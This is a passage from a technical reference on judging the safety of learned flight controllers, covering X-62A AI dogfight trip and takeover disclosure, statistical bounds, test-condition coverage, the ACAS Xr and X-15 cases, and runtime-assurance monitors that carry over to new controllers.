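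Hefron, the program manager, extended the claim to the flights before the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, he said that the two pilots aboard switched between agents to evaluate them but never had to take control away from the AI. However, the pilots could also have ended bad behavior by switching agents, and nobody has published how many switches followed poor flying.

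The magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the official total includes the dogfights. Under either count, the two statements together cover pilot takeovers in ACE through September 2023, but not those in AACO, which shared the December 2022 flights.

In *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, Niles mentioned the 21 flights and then wrote that the safety pilots "never had to take over from the algorithms." The announcement made this claim only for the dogfights, although Hefron's remark supports the broader claim. Neither is evidence that the automatic protection never acted.

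There is less evidence about later flights. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during Kendall's flight. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* mentions about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. That figure may be an approximation of the official 21, or it may refer to later flights with no published takeover count.

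Two other remarks could hint at trips, but neither shows that an agent caused one. In a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a speaker calls the X-62A's safety features "instrumental in allowing us to take elevated technical risks." A safety feature can justify taking a risk without ever acting. Gray, who was a safety pilot for ACE, described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, but VISTA had flown other experiments under the same trip system for decades, so his description may come from those.

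Even the meaning of "safety trips" is unclear. The Air Current uses the term for the aircraft's system of over 200 limits, while The War Zone describes the trips as part of the agents and includes rules about weapons among them. Anyone requesting a trip count should specify which layer of protection they mean.

### The closest published data

The Guardrails paper comes closest to publishing a trip count, though a human was flying in its tests. Singletary and colleagues give no total, but they plot the weight $\lambda$ over time, which shows when the software took control. In one test, the software began to intervene at about 100 seconds, returned control at about 150 seconds and intervened again at about 180. Another test lasted 10 minutes and included repeated interventions. Counting each of the 14 test points as one demand may therefore undercount the demands, although interventions within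 one run are not fully independent.

The plots also show a pilot takeover at about 140 seconds, which ended a test that combined a geofence with a minimum altitude. Nothing in the account suggests that the software had failed. A simple count of takeovers would include this event along with any in which the pilot had to rescue the aircraft.

One aim of the load-limit test was to avoid setting off VISTA's own safety trips. Guardrails held commands to 4 g, well below the aircraft's experimental limit of 6.8 g. A limiter like this could reduce safety trips during AI flights even if the agent did not improve.

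### What the missing number would change

The following trip counts are hypothetical. They assume that every trip was a genuine demand, every recovery succeeded and all trips occurred in the 17 hours reported for December 2022.

| Hypothetical trips | 95% upper limit on fallback failure per demand | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.9 |

Fifty trips would be strong evidence that the fallback works but would give little support to the controller. Multiplying the trip rate by the upper limit on the fallback's chance of failure gives at most 0.17 failed rescues per hour for 50 trips and 0.13 for five, close to the limit of 0.18 already obtained from the accident-free hours. Knowing the trip count would therefore add little to the estimate of the accident rate for the system as flown. It would show how much each part contributed to safety, which matters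 if someone changes the controller or removes the safety pilot.

The limit depends on how many trips were false and how many recoveries failed, as well as on the total number of trips. If 45 of the 50 trips were false, only five would be genuine demands and the limit would return to 45%. The false trips would still have tested the disengagement and handover, but from states that were not leading to harm. If one of 50 genuine recoveries had failed, the limit would be 9%. If one of five had failed, it would be 66%.

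Until someone publishes the trip count, an evaluator should assume no trips when judging the fallback and many trips when judging the controller. Using the same count for both would favor one of them.

### Why a low trip rate is ambiguous

Suppose the Air Force did publish a count, and it was low. Leaving false trips aside, the trip rate is

$$r=e\,(1-c)\,m$$

where $e$ is how often per hour the agent would carry the aircraft past a limit if nothing intervened, $c$ is the share of these events that the crew stops first, and $m$ is the share of the rest in which the monitor trips. Very different systems can produce the same $r$. The values below are again hypothetical.

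| Explanation | $e$ | $c$ | $m$ | Trips per hour | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good controller | 0.1, even in hard conditions | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Distance from each limit during the hardest runs |
| Lenient monitor | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Flight recordings checked against independently chosen limits |
| Mild conditions | 0.1 in the test, 1 in harder conditions | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Trips per run, sorted by difficulty |
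| Early intervention by the crew | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | Time and reason for every takeover, stopping call and change of agent, with a simulation of what the agent would have done next |

Some evidence from the X-62A program suggests a good controller. Shield AI reports that pilots found an early agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. Engineers then trained it to control its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and precision and safety improved in the next tests. This suggests that $e$ fell, but a low rate for the latest agent would therefore not describe the earlier ones.

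VISTA's limits are tight, so a monitor is unlikely to be lenient on quantities such as load. Leniency is more plausible for hazards that no limit covers. During some Guardrails tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch angle to prevent this. Because Guardrails lacked those limits, a count of its interventions would not have shown the problem.

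Mild conditions are also plausible. When *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2025, VISTA had not yet flown against uncooperative opponents or in contested environments. Mild conditions and a good controller both reduce $e$, so more flying in the same conditions cannot distinguish them.

Early intervention is the hardest possibility for outsiders to rule out. Hefron's statement covers takeovers, but not calls to stop or changes of agent. Any simulation of what would have happened without the intervention also has to be accurate, and both DARPA and Shield AI found differences between simulation and flight.

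### Reasons for secrecy

No official has publicly explained why the trip counts are missing. Hefron gave classification as the reason for withholding the dogfight results, and it could apply here too. A list of trips with speeds, angles and times might reveal tactics. The agents in the 2026 intercepts used classified infrared data, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the cause of a trip could expose a weakness in the sensor.

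A total trip count would reveal much less. The Air Force has already released the closest distance and speed of the dogfights, and the Guardrails paper contains plots of load, roll rate and altitude from the same aircraft. Trip counts grouped into broad types, such as load or altitude, would probably be no more sensitive than those plots.

Competition between vendors is a more practical obstacle. Four developers supplied agents for ACE, and none would want to be known for the most trips. Publishing one total for all four would protect them, but a total for only two vendors would not, because each could subtract its own trips and learn the other's. The Air Force can also leave a company unnamed, as it did with the third-party agent in HAVE HOLIDAYS. Vendors are more willing to share favorable numbers. For example, a co-founder of Shield AI told The War Zone that its AI fighter pilot wins 99.9%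 of engagements.

The concern about small samples is justified. If two equally good controllers flew the same number of hours and had four trips between them, the split would be three to one or more uneven more than 60% of the time. Readers would probably still rank the vendors on that difference. Publishing the hours and an uncertainty range with each count would help, and so would publishing a single total for all vendors. Leaving the counts unpublished does not prevent misreading either, as Flying's comparison of the AI with human pilots shows.

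### How selective disclosure biases an estimate

Suppose 10 flight series would each average one trip, and teams announce the count only when it is zero. By chance, about four of the 10 will have no trips. A reader who sees only those four announcements will estimate a trip rate of zero. More series would produce more such announcements and make the reader more confident in that wrong estimate.

A missing trip count can be evidence that trips occurred, depending on what the team usually publishes. A reader might start with even odds that a series had no trips. If the team would announce a count of zero 80% of the time and would never announce any other count, silence should lower the probability of zero trips to 17%. If the team never publishes trip counts, the probability should stay at 50%. The Air Force announced zero takeovers but gave no trip count, which is only slight evidence that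 there were some trips, because the staff who wrote the announcement may have considered trips too technical, or too routine on VISTA, to mention.

The flights that receive attention can also be a biased sample. The dogfights came after months of revisions, and officials presumably chose trusted agents for the flight with the Air Force secretary aboard. Zero takeovers on those flights would be a poor estimate of the number to expect on an agent's first day in the air.

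Companies can also publish only part of a result. The Aviationist quotes a statement that cites the "over 100 test points" flown by Have Remy's agents as proof that training transferred well from simulation. If each test point was one run, readers know there were more than 100 runs, but not how many ended because the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. If none did, the upper limit on the rate of such endings would be about 3% per run.

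### What other programs' interventions can show

NASA's F-15 flights are a good model for recording trips. In 2006, NASA let neural networks adjust the aircraft's controls in flight while engineers simulated damage, for example by locking one of the tail surfaces. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes a "floating limiter" that monitored the networks' commands. It allowed quick changes within a small window that could move slowly, so a large, gradual correction for damage could pass. The system disengaged if a command crossed a fixed outer boundary or stayed at the edge of the window for too long.

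*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) gives separate limits on the aircraft's motion for two envelopes, one allowing up to 2.1 g and the other up to 5 g. With the same networks and the same flying, the program's 3-g target-tracking task would trip the system in the narrower envelope but not in the wider one. Whenever the aircraft left the selected envelope, it returned to conventional control and sent a distinct flag to the control room. These flags are easy to count, and outsiders could interpret the count because the limits are public.

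Even this system would have missed some interventions. Engineers wanted an onboard monitor for structural loads, but the software needed more memory than the flight computer had. Instead, they restricted the flights to maneuvers with predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit, and people in the control room watched the loads. If someone in the control room had called off a maneuver, that would have been a stopping call, not a trip.

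For drones, *SOTER* (2018) reports both successful interventions and crashes. SOTER is a programming framework that pairs untrusted software with a safe controller and a monitor. In the experiment, a simulated drone running the real drone's autopilot software flew between random points for 104 hours. Because all of these hours were simulated, none belong in a flight record. The untrusted software included a route planner with bugs that the researchers had added deliberately.

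The safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. If the two groups are separate, as that definition implies, the protection failed on 34 of 143 demands, or 24%. A reader who saw only the 109 successes could have calculated an upper limit of less than 3% on the failure rate.

In every crash, the monitor had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough. The framework's safety proof assumes that each component runs on schedule. The researchers expected a real-time operating system, which guarantees timing, to prevent such crashes. They report that the untrusted software was in control more than 96% of the time "without sacrificing" performance. That figure does not show that the drone was safe, since it crashed about once every three hours.

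In California, public counts led news outlets to rank self-driving car companies by miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. For years, the state required companies testing on its roads to report these events, and the companies also reported their mileage.

The ranking was misleading because companies drove on different roads and decided for themselves which takeovers safety had required. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the testing more dangerous. Google's first report, from 2015, lists 69 takeovers for safety reasons. When Google simulated what would have happened without them, the car hit something in only 13 cases. If the simulations were right, counting every takeover as a demand would have overstated the number of demands about fivefold.

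### A minimum disclosure

A flight program could avoid most of these problems by committing to a short list of counts before flying and publishing those counts for every series, even when they are zero. The aircraft can collect much of this data automatically. On the VENOM F-16s, for example, a recording of the pilot's control switch, which DARPA describes, would capture each takeover, and the pilot would only have to add the reason.

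| Item | Smallest useful release | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours under learned control, and runs attempted | Tactics and combat results |
| Versions | Number flown, with separate hours and trips for the latest | Developers' names and code |
| Trips | Count for each layer of protection, by broad type of limit | Exact thresholds and flight traces |
| False trips | Count, and the rule for classifying them | Details of each event |
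| Recoveries | Number that succeeded and number that needed extra help from the pilot | The maneuvers |
| Missed trips | Times the aircraft passed a limit and the monitor did not act | The size of each excursion |
| Pilot takeovers | Separate counts for routine, precautionary and necessary takeovers | Crew names and cockpit recordings |
| Other interventions | Stopping calls and changes of agent caused by the agent's behavior | Radio transcripts |

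## Compare the test conditions with operational use

Even a complete record of trips and takeovers would cover only the conditions in which the test aircraft flew. To apply the record to operational flying, an evaluator has to work out how much of that flying resembles the tests and decide what to assume about the rest.

### Bound the risk in each condition

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the conditions of the intended use, including altitude, weather, traffic, the opponent's behavior, and the state of the aircraft's sensors and structure.
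2. Mark the conditions that the tests visited, with the hours and demands in each.
3. Estimate the share of operational flying that each condition will take up.
4. Calculate a limit on the accident rate in each condition, and combine the limits according to the shares.

If condition $i$ takes up a share $w_i$ of operational hours and has an accident rate $A_i$, the overall rate is

$$A=\sum_i w_i A_i$$

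Suppose the tests covered conditions that make up 90% of operational use, in the same proportions as in use, and produced no accident in $n$ hours. The zero-failure bound of $3/n$ applies to that 90%, so

$$A\le 0.9\times\frac{3}{n}+0.1\times A_{\text{untested}}$$

Test hours appear only in the first term. The table below assumes that the untested conditions cause one accident per 1,000 hours.

| Accident-free test hours | Tested conditions, accidents per 100,000 operational hours | Untested conditions | Total |
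|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 10 | 12.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 10 | 10.3 |

No matter how long the team flies, the total stays above 10 accidents per 100,000 hours, more than three times the fighter target of three. Even if the tested conditions produced no accidents, meeting the target would require fewer than 30 accidents per 100,000 hours in the untested conditions. Evidence for that lower rate must come from sources other than these flights.

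Tests rarely visit conditions in the same proportions as operational use. The chance of a clean record in every condition is $e^{-\sum n_iA_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of test hours in condition $i$, so a clean record limits $\sum n_iA_i$ to about 3. In the worst case, all of that risk lies in the condition that the tests neglected most. The limit for the tested part is then

$$\sum_{\text{tested}} w_iA_i\le 3\,\max_i\frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

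If a team flies 990 hours at high altitude and 10 hours at low altitude, but operational flying will be split evenly between the two, the limit is 0.15 accidents per hour. Twenty test hours split evenly would have given the same limit.

An evaluator judging the fallback should weight each condition by its share of the demands on it rather than its share of hours. A condition that takes up 1% of the hours but produces demands 100 times as often as the others accounts for about half of all demands.

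The learned controller may also change the shares. For example, recordings of human pilots would underestimate how often an agent like Have Remy's missile evader flies at negative g.

Conditions also occur together, but separate flights in cloud and with a faulty airspeed sensor do not test both at once. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so engineers have to group the combinations and argue that those in each group are alike. Hours in a similar condition may have some value, as winter driving did for summer driving in the self-driving example, but the evaluator has to justify how much less they count.

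### The X-62A flights and uncrewed combat

The table compares the X-62A's published test conditions with those an uncrewed combat aircraft could encounter. No single flight had all the restrictions in the middle column.

| Condition | X-62A flights under AI control | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | At least 10,000 feet in the dogfights | Sometimes low, to hide from radar |
| Distance from other aircraft | At least 1,000 feet in the dogfights | Much less in close formation or aerial refueling |
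| Airspace | Prepared test range | Contested, or shared with unknown traffic |
| Opponent | Simulated, or a known crewed jet taking part in the test | Hides its position and intentions |
| Missiles | Simulated | Real, with late or false warnings |
| Takeoff | Flown by the crew in Have Remy | Automatic or remotely controlled |
| Weather | No planned flights in severe weather reported | Cloud, ice and turbulence |
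| Jamming, sensor faults and damage | None reported as test conditions | Likely in a war |
| Last line of protection | Safety pilot aboard | Software, or a person at the end of a radio link |

The altitude and separation limits come from Shield AI. An aircraft diving straight down at 500 knots from the 10,000-foot limit would hit the desert around Edwards in about 12 seconds if the limit is measured from the ground, or about nine seconds if it is measured from sea level. A safety pilot has time to act in either case. The same dive from 500 feet above the ground would take 0.6 seconds.

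Tests with simulated missiles remove the danger of a real attack, and they can also leave out warning errors and battle damage. The computer that generates the missile has its exact position, so the agent receives accurate warnings unless engineers deliberately add errors. In Have Remy, a simulated hit ended the run and the crew took over an undamaged jet. After a real hit that left the aircraft flyable, the agent would have to control an airframe that responded differently.

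A generous assumption is that half of an uncrewed combat aircraft's flying would resemble the X-62A tests. All the reported X-62A flights together give an upper limit of about 0.05 accidents per hour, even ignoring software changes. The first term would then be 0.025 per hour, or 2,500 accidents per 100,000 hours. If further testing reduced that term to zero, meeting the fighter target would still require fewer than six accidents per 100,000 hours in the other half, which includes most of the hard conditions in the table.

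The protections that make these tests safe also prevent some of the situations an evaluator wants to see. Suppose an agent has a fault that would make it pursue its target into the ground once in every 50 hours of low-level fighting. With a floor of 10,000 feet, the crew would stop the fight long before the aircraft came near the ground. The log would show a routine call to stop, or nothing if the fight ended first. The ground-collision protection would not have had to act, and the team might not discover the fault.

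The altitude floor is still the right choice, because letting an unproven agent fight near the ground would be reckless. The evaluator should record low-altitude fighting as untested, with zero hours and zero demands.

### Differences between simulation and flight

Simulation can be used to examine conditions not tested in flight, and the X-62A program relied on it heavily. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents. To be ready for live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of the matches it started with the advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Engineers also scored how smoothly it controlled the aircraft and how accurate its gun attacks were, and they tested the software on real aircraft hardware before flying.

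In flight, pilots noticed overly aggressive gun approaches that the simulations had not exposed, and Shield AI does not explain why. The scoring may have rewarded a quick kill without penalizing an approach that a pilot on board would find dangerous, or the real aircraft may have responded differently from the simulated one. In either case, running more simulated fights with the same scoring and aircraft model would not have fixed the problem.

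Neither Shield AI nor DARPA published a list of the differences between simulation and flight. Such a list would help an evaluator decide how far to trust the simulator in other conditions. If the real aircraft always responded a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, engineers could correct the simulator once and use it for many conditions. If the differences appeared only in violent maneuvers, where the monitor matters most, they would be hardest to correct.

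The randomized training that Aerospace America describes for Have Remy made the agents less dependent on one accurate simulator, and it worked at least for the flight conditions over Edwards. But random variation can prepare an agent only for changes in the quantities that engineers choose to vary, so training with many different aircraft weights does not prepare an agent to fly with a missing tail surface.

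### Collision avoidance near an airport

Reliable Robotics, a California company developing autonomous aircraft, compared conditions more systematically in flights in August 2025 under a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its Cessna Caravan flew 14 planned encounters with other aircraft away from Hollister Municipal Airport, 18 at the edge of the airport's surrounding area and 24 inside that area.

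The flights tested ACAS Xr, one of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA developed with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers calculate ACAS X's logic in advance from a model of aircraft encounters, and on these flights the system could only show warnings and suggested maneuvers to a remote pilot. It is therefore not a learned controller of the kind this reference covers. But its designers gave it different limits for different settings, so it is a useful test of whether software behaves as expected when the setting changes.

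Away from airports, ACAS Xr uses a horizontal limit of 4,000 feet and a limit of 35 seconds on the approximate time until the aircraft come too close. Near airports, where aircraft normally fly closer together, these limits drop to 1,500 feet and zero seconds. The vertical limit is 450 feet in both settings.

In flight, the prototype did not apply the airport logic correctly. Most of its information about the other aircraft came from transponder replies that gave no direction, and the supplier, Sagetech, had not programmed the airport mode for tracks of that type. Ground tests with the flight hardware had missed the fault because they used other types of track. As a result, few if any of the 24 encounters flown near the airport tested the airport limits.

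An evaluator with a checklist of conditions could easily have marked "near an airport" as tested 24 times. The checklist would also have needed an entry for the source of the traffic data, a much less obvious condition than altitude or weather.

The advice was often poor. The remote pilot judged that 31 encounters required a warning or guidance:

- ACAS Xr gave no warning or guidance in four of the 31.
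- It gave appropriate guidance in 21, or 67.7%.
- The pilot rated its response as too late in eight, or 25.8%, and somewhat late in another six.
- In one encounter, the suggested maneuver would have taken the aircraft toward or into terrain.

These are one pilot's judgments, and Reliable Robotics suspects that bad transponder tracks caused much of the trouble, because their range errors ran to thousands of feet. In ground tests with clean, simulated tracks, the guidance had been timely and appropriate. The flight results show that this performance did not carry over to the tracks available in the air, but they do not prove that the avoidance logic is bad.

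In 2026, AIN's *Reliable Completes FAA Detect-and-avoid Flight Tests Near Airports* gave a more favorable account, reporting on the company's word that the tests had confirmed that ACAS X behaves differently near airports. ACAS X is designed to do so, but the company's final report to the FAA describes a prototype that failed to switch its behavior properly. Brandon Suarez, a vice president at the company, told AIN that the flight data would be "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment", and the fault that the ground tests missed supports his point.

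Safety precautions also made these flights less demanding than operational use. The two aircraft had to stay at least 2,500 feet apart. Away from the airport, they could still break the 4,000-foot separation limit. Near the airport, the limit was 1,500 feet, so the crews could create only a *predicted* violation. A safety pilot then separated the aircraft, so nobody tested whether following the guidance would have worked.

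The team tried to create one kind of demand artificially, using a small drone that had to stay below 400 feet. Engineers planned to add 3,600 feet to the altitude in its radar track so that it would appear in the Caravan's path on the computer. The radar never detected the drone, and ACAS Xr issued no alerts. Four of the five attempts still counted as acceptable test points because both aircraft reached their planned positions on time.

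### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 rocket plane shows the risk of flying an aircraft with a good record in conditions that the record doesn't cover. Its adaptive control system was not a learned controller, but people could have cited its successful flights as evidence of reliability in the same way.

The three X-15s made 199 flights, but only the third aircraft carried this adaptive system. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports 65 flights with it. The fatal flight was the 65th, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, so the system had flown 64 times before then. At about 12 minutes each after release from the carrier aircraft, those 64 flights total roughly 13 hours, somewhat less than the 17 hours reported for the X-62A in December 2022.

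By the zero-failure bound, the 64 successful flights before the accident were consistent with a loss probability of up to 4.6% per flight. The accident brought the observed rate to one loss in 65 flights, or 1.5%, which is within that limit, so it did not contradict the statistics.

The system raised its gain until the control surfaces were on the verge of oscillating, and was designed to keep the gain at that level. High gain helped in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the gain had to fall as the aircraft descended into denser air. The system adjusted the gain based on the oscillation it measured in a narrow band of frequencies. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two ways this method could set the gain incorrectly. Electrical noise in that band could make the system reduce the gain unnecessarily. A large, slow signal could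 saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain would rise too far.

If the gain rose too far, the system could command the surfaces to move faster than their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The surfaces would then lag behind the commands and keep oscillating. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so reaching the rate limit in one axis could leave no control in the other. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights for this reason.

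On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams launched with all systems operating normally. A minute later, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod started arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had never run on a high-altitude flight before. Management had not required environmental testing because the equipment did not count as critical to flight.

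The noise repeatedly pushed the gains too low. Adams reported malfunction lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about Mach 5. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive at Mach 4.7, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up.

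Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillations created the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also find that:

- ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions became clear
- the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to
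- the main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams's responses suggest that he read one as the other.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures together with oversights in the design of the pilot's displays and controls. "The adaptive controller crashed the X-15" is therefore a fair description of only the final seconds of the accident.

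*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives a rival reconstruction that puts more weight on the aircraft itself. It simulates a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. This loss took the aircraft far outside the model used to design the controller and reproduced the drift, spin and oscillation. A modern adaptive controller withstood the same simulated failure. However, the 80% loss was an assumption meant to represent the electrical disturbance, and the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. The NASA analyses are better grounded because they use data from the flight. In both explanations, the controller was operating in conditions it was not designed to handle.

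This state was partly foreseeable. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the brief losses of roll control were a warning that would not have appeared in a count of accidents. But the 64 flights had not tested the combination of prolonged electrical noise, a hypersonic spin and a steep dive into thickening air. The noise lasted less than three minutes, about 0.4% of the system's total flight time.

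Extensive testing under other conditions would not have helped much. In a simulator study, NASA engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that it would have been unflyable without assistance, and the adaptive system still gave acceptable handling. This was good evidence that the system could tolerate aerodynamic changes, but the trouble on the fatal flight began with an electrical fault.

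The accident is also a single case, so it does not show that adaptive or learned control is generally unsafe. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Restricted uses that the records could support

Limited conditions are appropriate early in a flight-test build-up. A team that put a new agent into low cloud with a damaged wing on its first flight would learn little and might kill the crew. The X-62A program has widened its conditions over time, from simulated opponents to a crewed F-16 and then to live infrared data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes DARPA's plans for later work with several agents that have incomplete information.

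Build-up can provide evidence if the team publishes results for each step. An agent whose trip rate stayed steady through several changes of opponent and sensor would deserve more confidence at the next modest change than one that had flown the same hours in a single setting. The argument for build-up fails only when someone uses the early steps to justify a use that belongs much later in the sequence.

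In the meantime, an operator can reduce the share of operational use that falls in untested conditions by restricting how the aircraft is used. A reliably enforced rule against flying in an untested condition cuts that condition's share to nearly zero without more test flights. Such rules work for altitude, airspace, time of day and most weather. They can't prevent sensor faults, or stop an opponent in war from jamming or damaging the aircraft. The aircraft therefore still needs a fallback that can handle the conditions the operator can't exclude.

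| Existing record | Restricted use it could support | Restrictions to keep |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A | More test flights, and supervised trials as a practice opponent for crewed jets | Altitude floor, separation, prepared range, safety trips and safety pilot |
| Gripen E | More supervised trials of combat beyond visual range | Conventional control laws flying the airframe, and a safety pilot |
| Cessna Citation II | More research flights following pitch- or roll-rate commands | Speeds and configurations already flown, calm air, and pilots with mechanical controls |
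| Loon balloons | Staying near a fixed point in similar stratospheric winds | Conventional safety layers |

Serving as a practice opponent is probably the operational use closest to the X-62A tests. An agent would fly mock fights over a range, much as it did against the F-16 in 2023, though trainees might fly less predictably than briefed test pilots. The record can justify a trial that keeps the existing protections and continues to collect data, but it does not justify removing the safety pilot.

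Loon's test conditions matched operational use most closely because its learned controller did its ordinary job in real winds, but its record lacks a count of overrides.

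## Decide whether the record carries over to a more capable controller

An operator who keeps an aircraft within tested conditions may still want to replace its learned controller with a better one. The new controller has no flight hours, so a claim about its safety has to rest mainly on the monitor and fallback.

### The case for ignoring the controller

Suppose engineers have verified the monitor and fallback against every command a controller could issue, and not just the commands that one controller tends to issue. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and $U$ the set of commands the aircraft accepts. The guarantee is then

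$$x(0)\in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in S \quad \text{for all } t\ge 0 \text{ and every sequence of commands } u_d(t)\in U$$

An aircraft that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the controller does. This guarantee does not depend on how the controller was built, so it also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. A more capable network may be better at selecting commands, but it selects them from the same set.

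The X-62A team works on this principle. It kept the same trip system while engineers replaced agents within hours, and an AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that they ran into no airworthiness or safety issues when they did this. Gray told The Air Current that not changing the trips was "hugely important" because the team was giving an airplane to "completely unproven robots."

The Guardrails flights are a more direct test because the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which should be harder to withstand than a competent controller's occasional mistakes. But pilots try only the violations they think of, and 14 test points can't cover every sequence of commands, so the argument also needs a proof.

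Laboratory work also supports this. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, trained 20 neural networks to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it. They did not enforce the safety constraints during training. They then ran four of the networks on small quadrotors that imitated spacecraft motion inside a cage, with a filter enforcing six limits on position and speed. The filter handled real-world disturbances. A second filter kept the quadrotors away from the walls and each other, so the experiment did not depend on the first filter alone.

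*FAITH* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers kept a learned filter fixed and trained a new controller through it. The new controller did about as well as the original, and in one reported comparison all its runs were safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that engineers can separate training for the task from enforcing safety.

The carry-over argument does not apply to some monitors. A common design simulates what the untrusted controller will do over the next few seconds and switches to the fallback if the simulation ends badly. Such a monitor depends on the specific controller, because a new controller requires new predictions. It can also switch too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which inertia and delay have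 made recovery impossible by the time the fallback takes over. The safe alternative is to switch while the fallback can still recover the aircraft. Auto GCAS and Guardrails do this without predicting what the controller will do, so they are better candidates for carry-over.

The claim about "every command" also has conditions. Hobbs and colleagues designed their filter for commands that arrive within set limits on rate and delay, which a larger and slower network might not meet. Singletary and colleagues assume that a small change in the aircraft's state changes the command by only a limited amount. Engineers would have to check that assumption for a controller that switches abruptly between maneuvers.

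### What a possibly perfect monitor is worth

No one can be certain that a monitor has no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much safety an assessor can claim when a monitor is only probably free of them.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hardwired and much simpler. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the chance that B is imperfect. "Perfect" means that B will never violate the critical safety requirements, however long it operates. Then

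$$P(\text{both fail on a demand})\le p_A\,p_B$$

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Imperfection is a permanent fact about B's design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

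The third step would not work for two ordinary systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000. Both are likely to fail on the same difficult demands, so the chance that they fail together is usually higher than one in a million.

Assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and a misunderstanding of the safety requirements could undermine their estimates of both. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term, $C$, which makes the bound approximately $C+p_Ap_B$. With their example values of $10^{-5}$ for $C$, $10^{-3}$ for $p_A$ and $10^{-2}$ for $p_B$, the bound is about $2\times10^{-5}$, and half of that comes from $C$.

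They also describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not need the assessor's beliefs to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, can be 85% confident that the chance of joint failure is below $10^{-8}$, because the two bounds are multiplied and the doubts of 5% and 10% are added. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

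An aircraft's controller works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby use a rate for the monitored version:

$$\text{rate of undetected failures}\le M+F_A\,P_B$$

$F_A$ is how many times per hour the controller violates a safety requirement, $P_B$ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and $M$ is the rate of failures from equipment the two share, such as sensors. If a controller fails once in 100 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, $F_A \times P_B$ is one undetected failure per 100,000 hours.

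The result supports carry-over if the monitor is perfect, because a perfect monitor makes no mistakes on any demand, including those that a new controller will cause. A measured success rate applies only to the mix of demands in the test. When the controller changes, a proof that covers every state may therefore be more useful than another thousand test dives.

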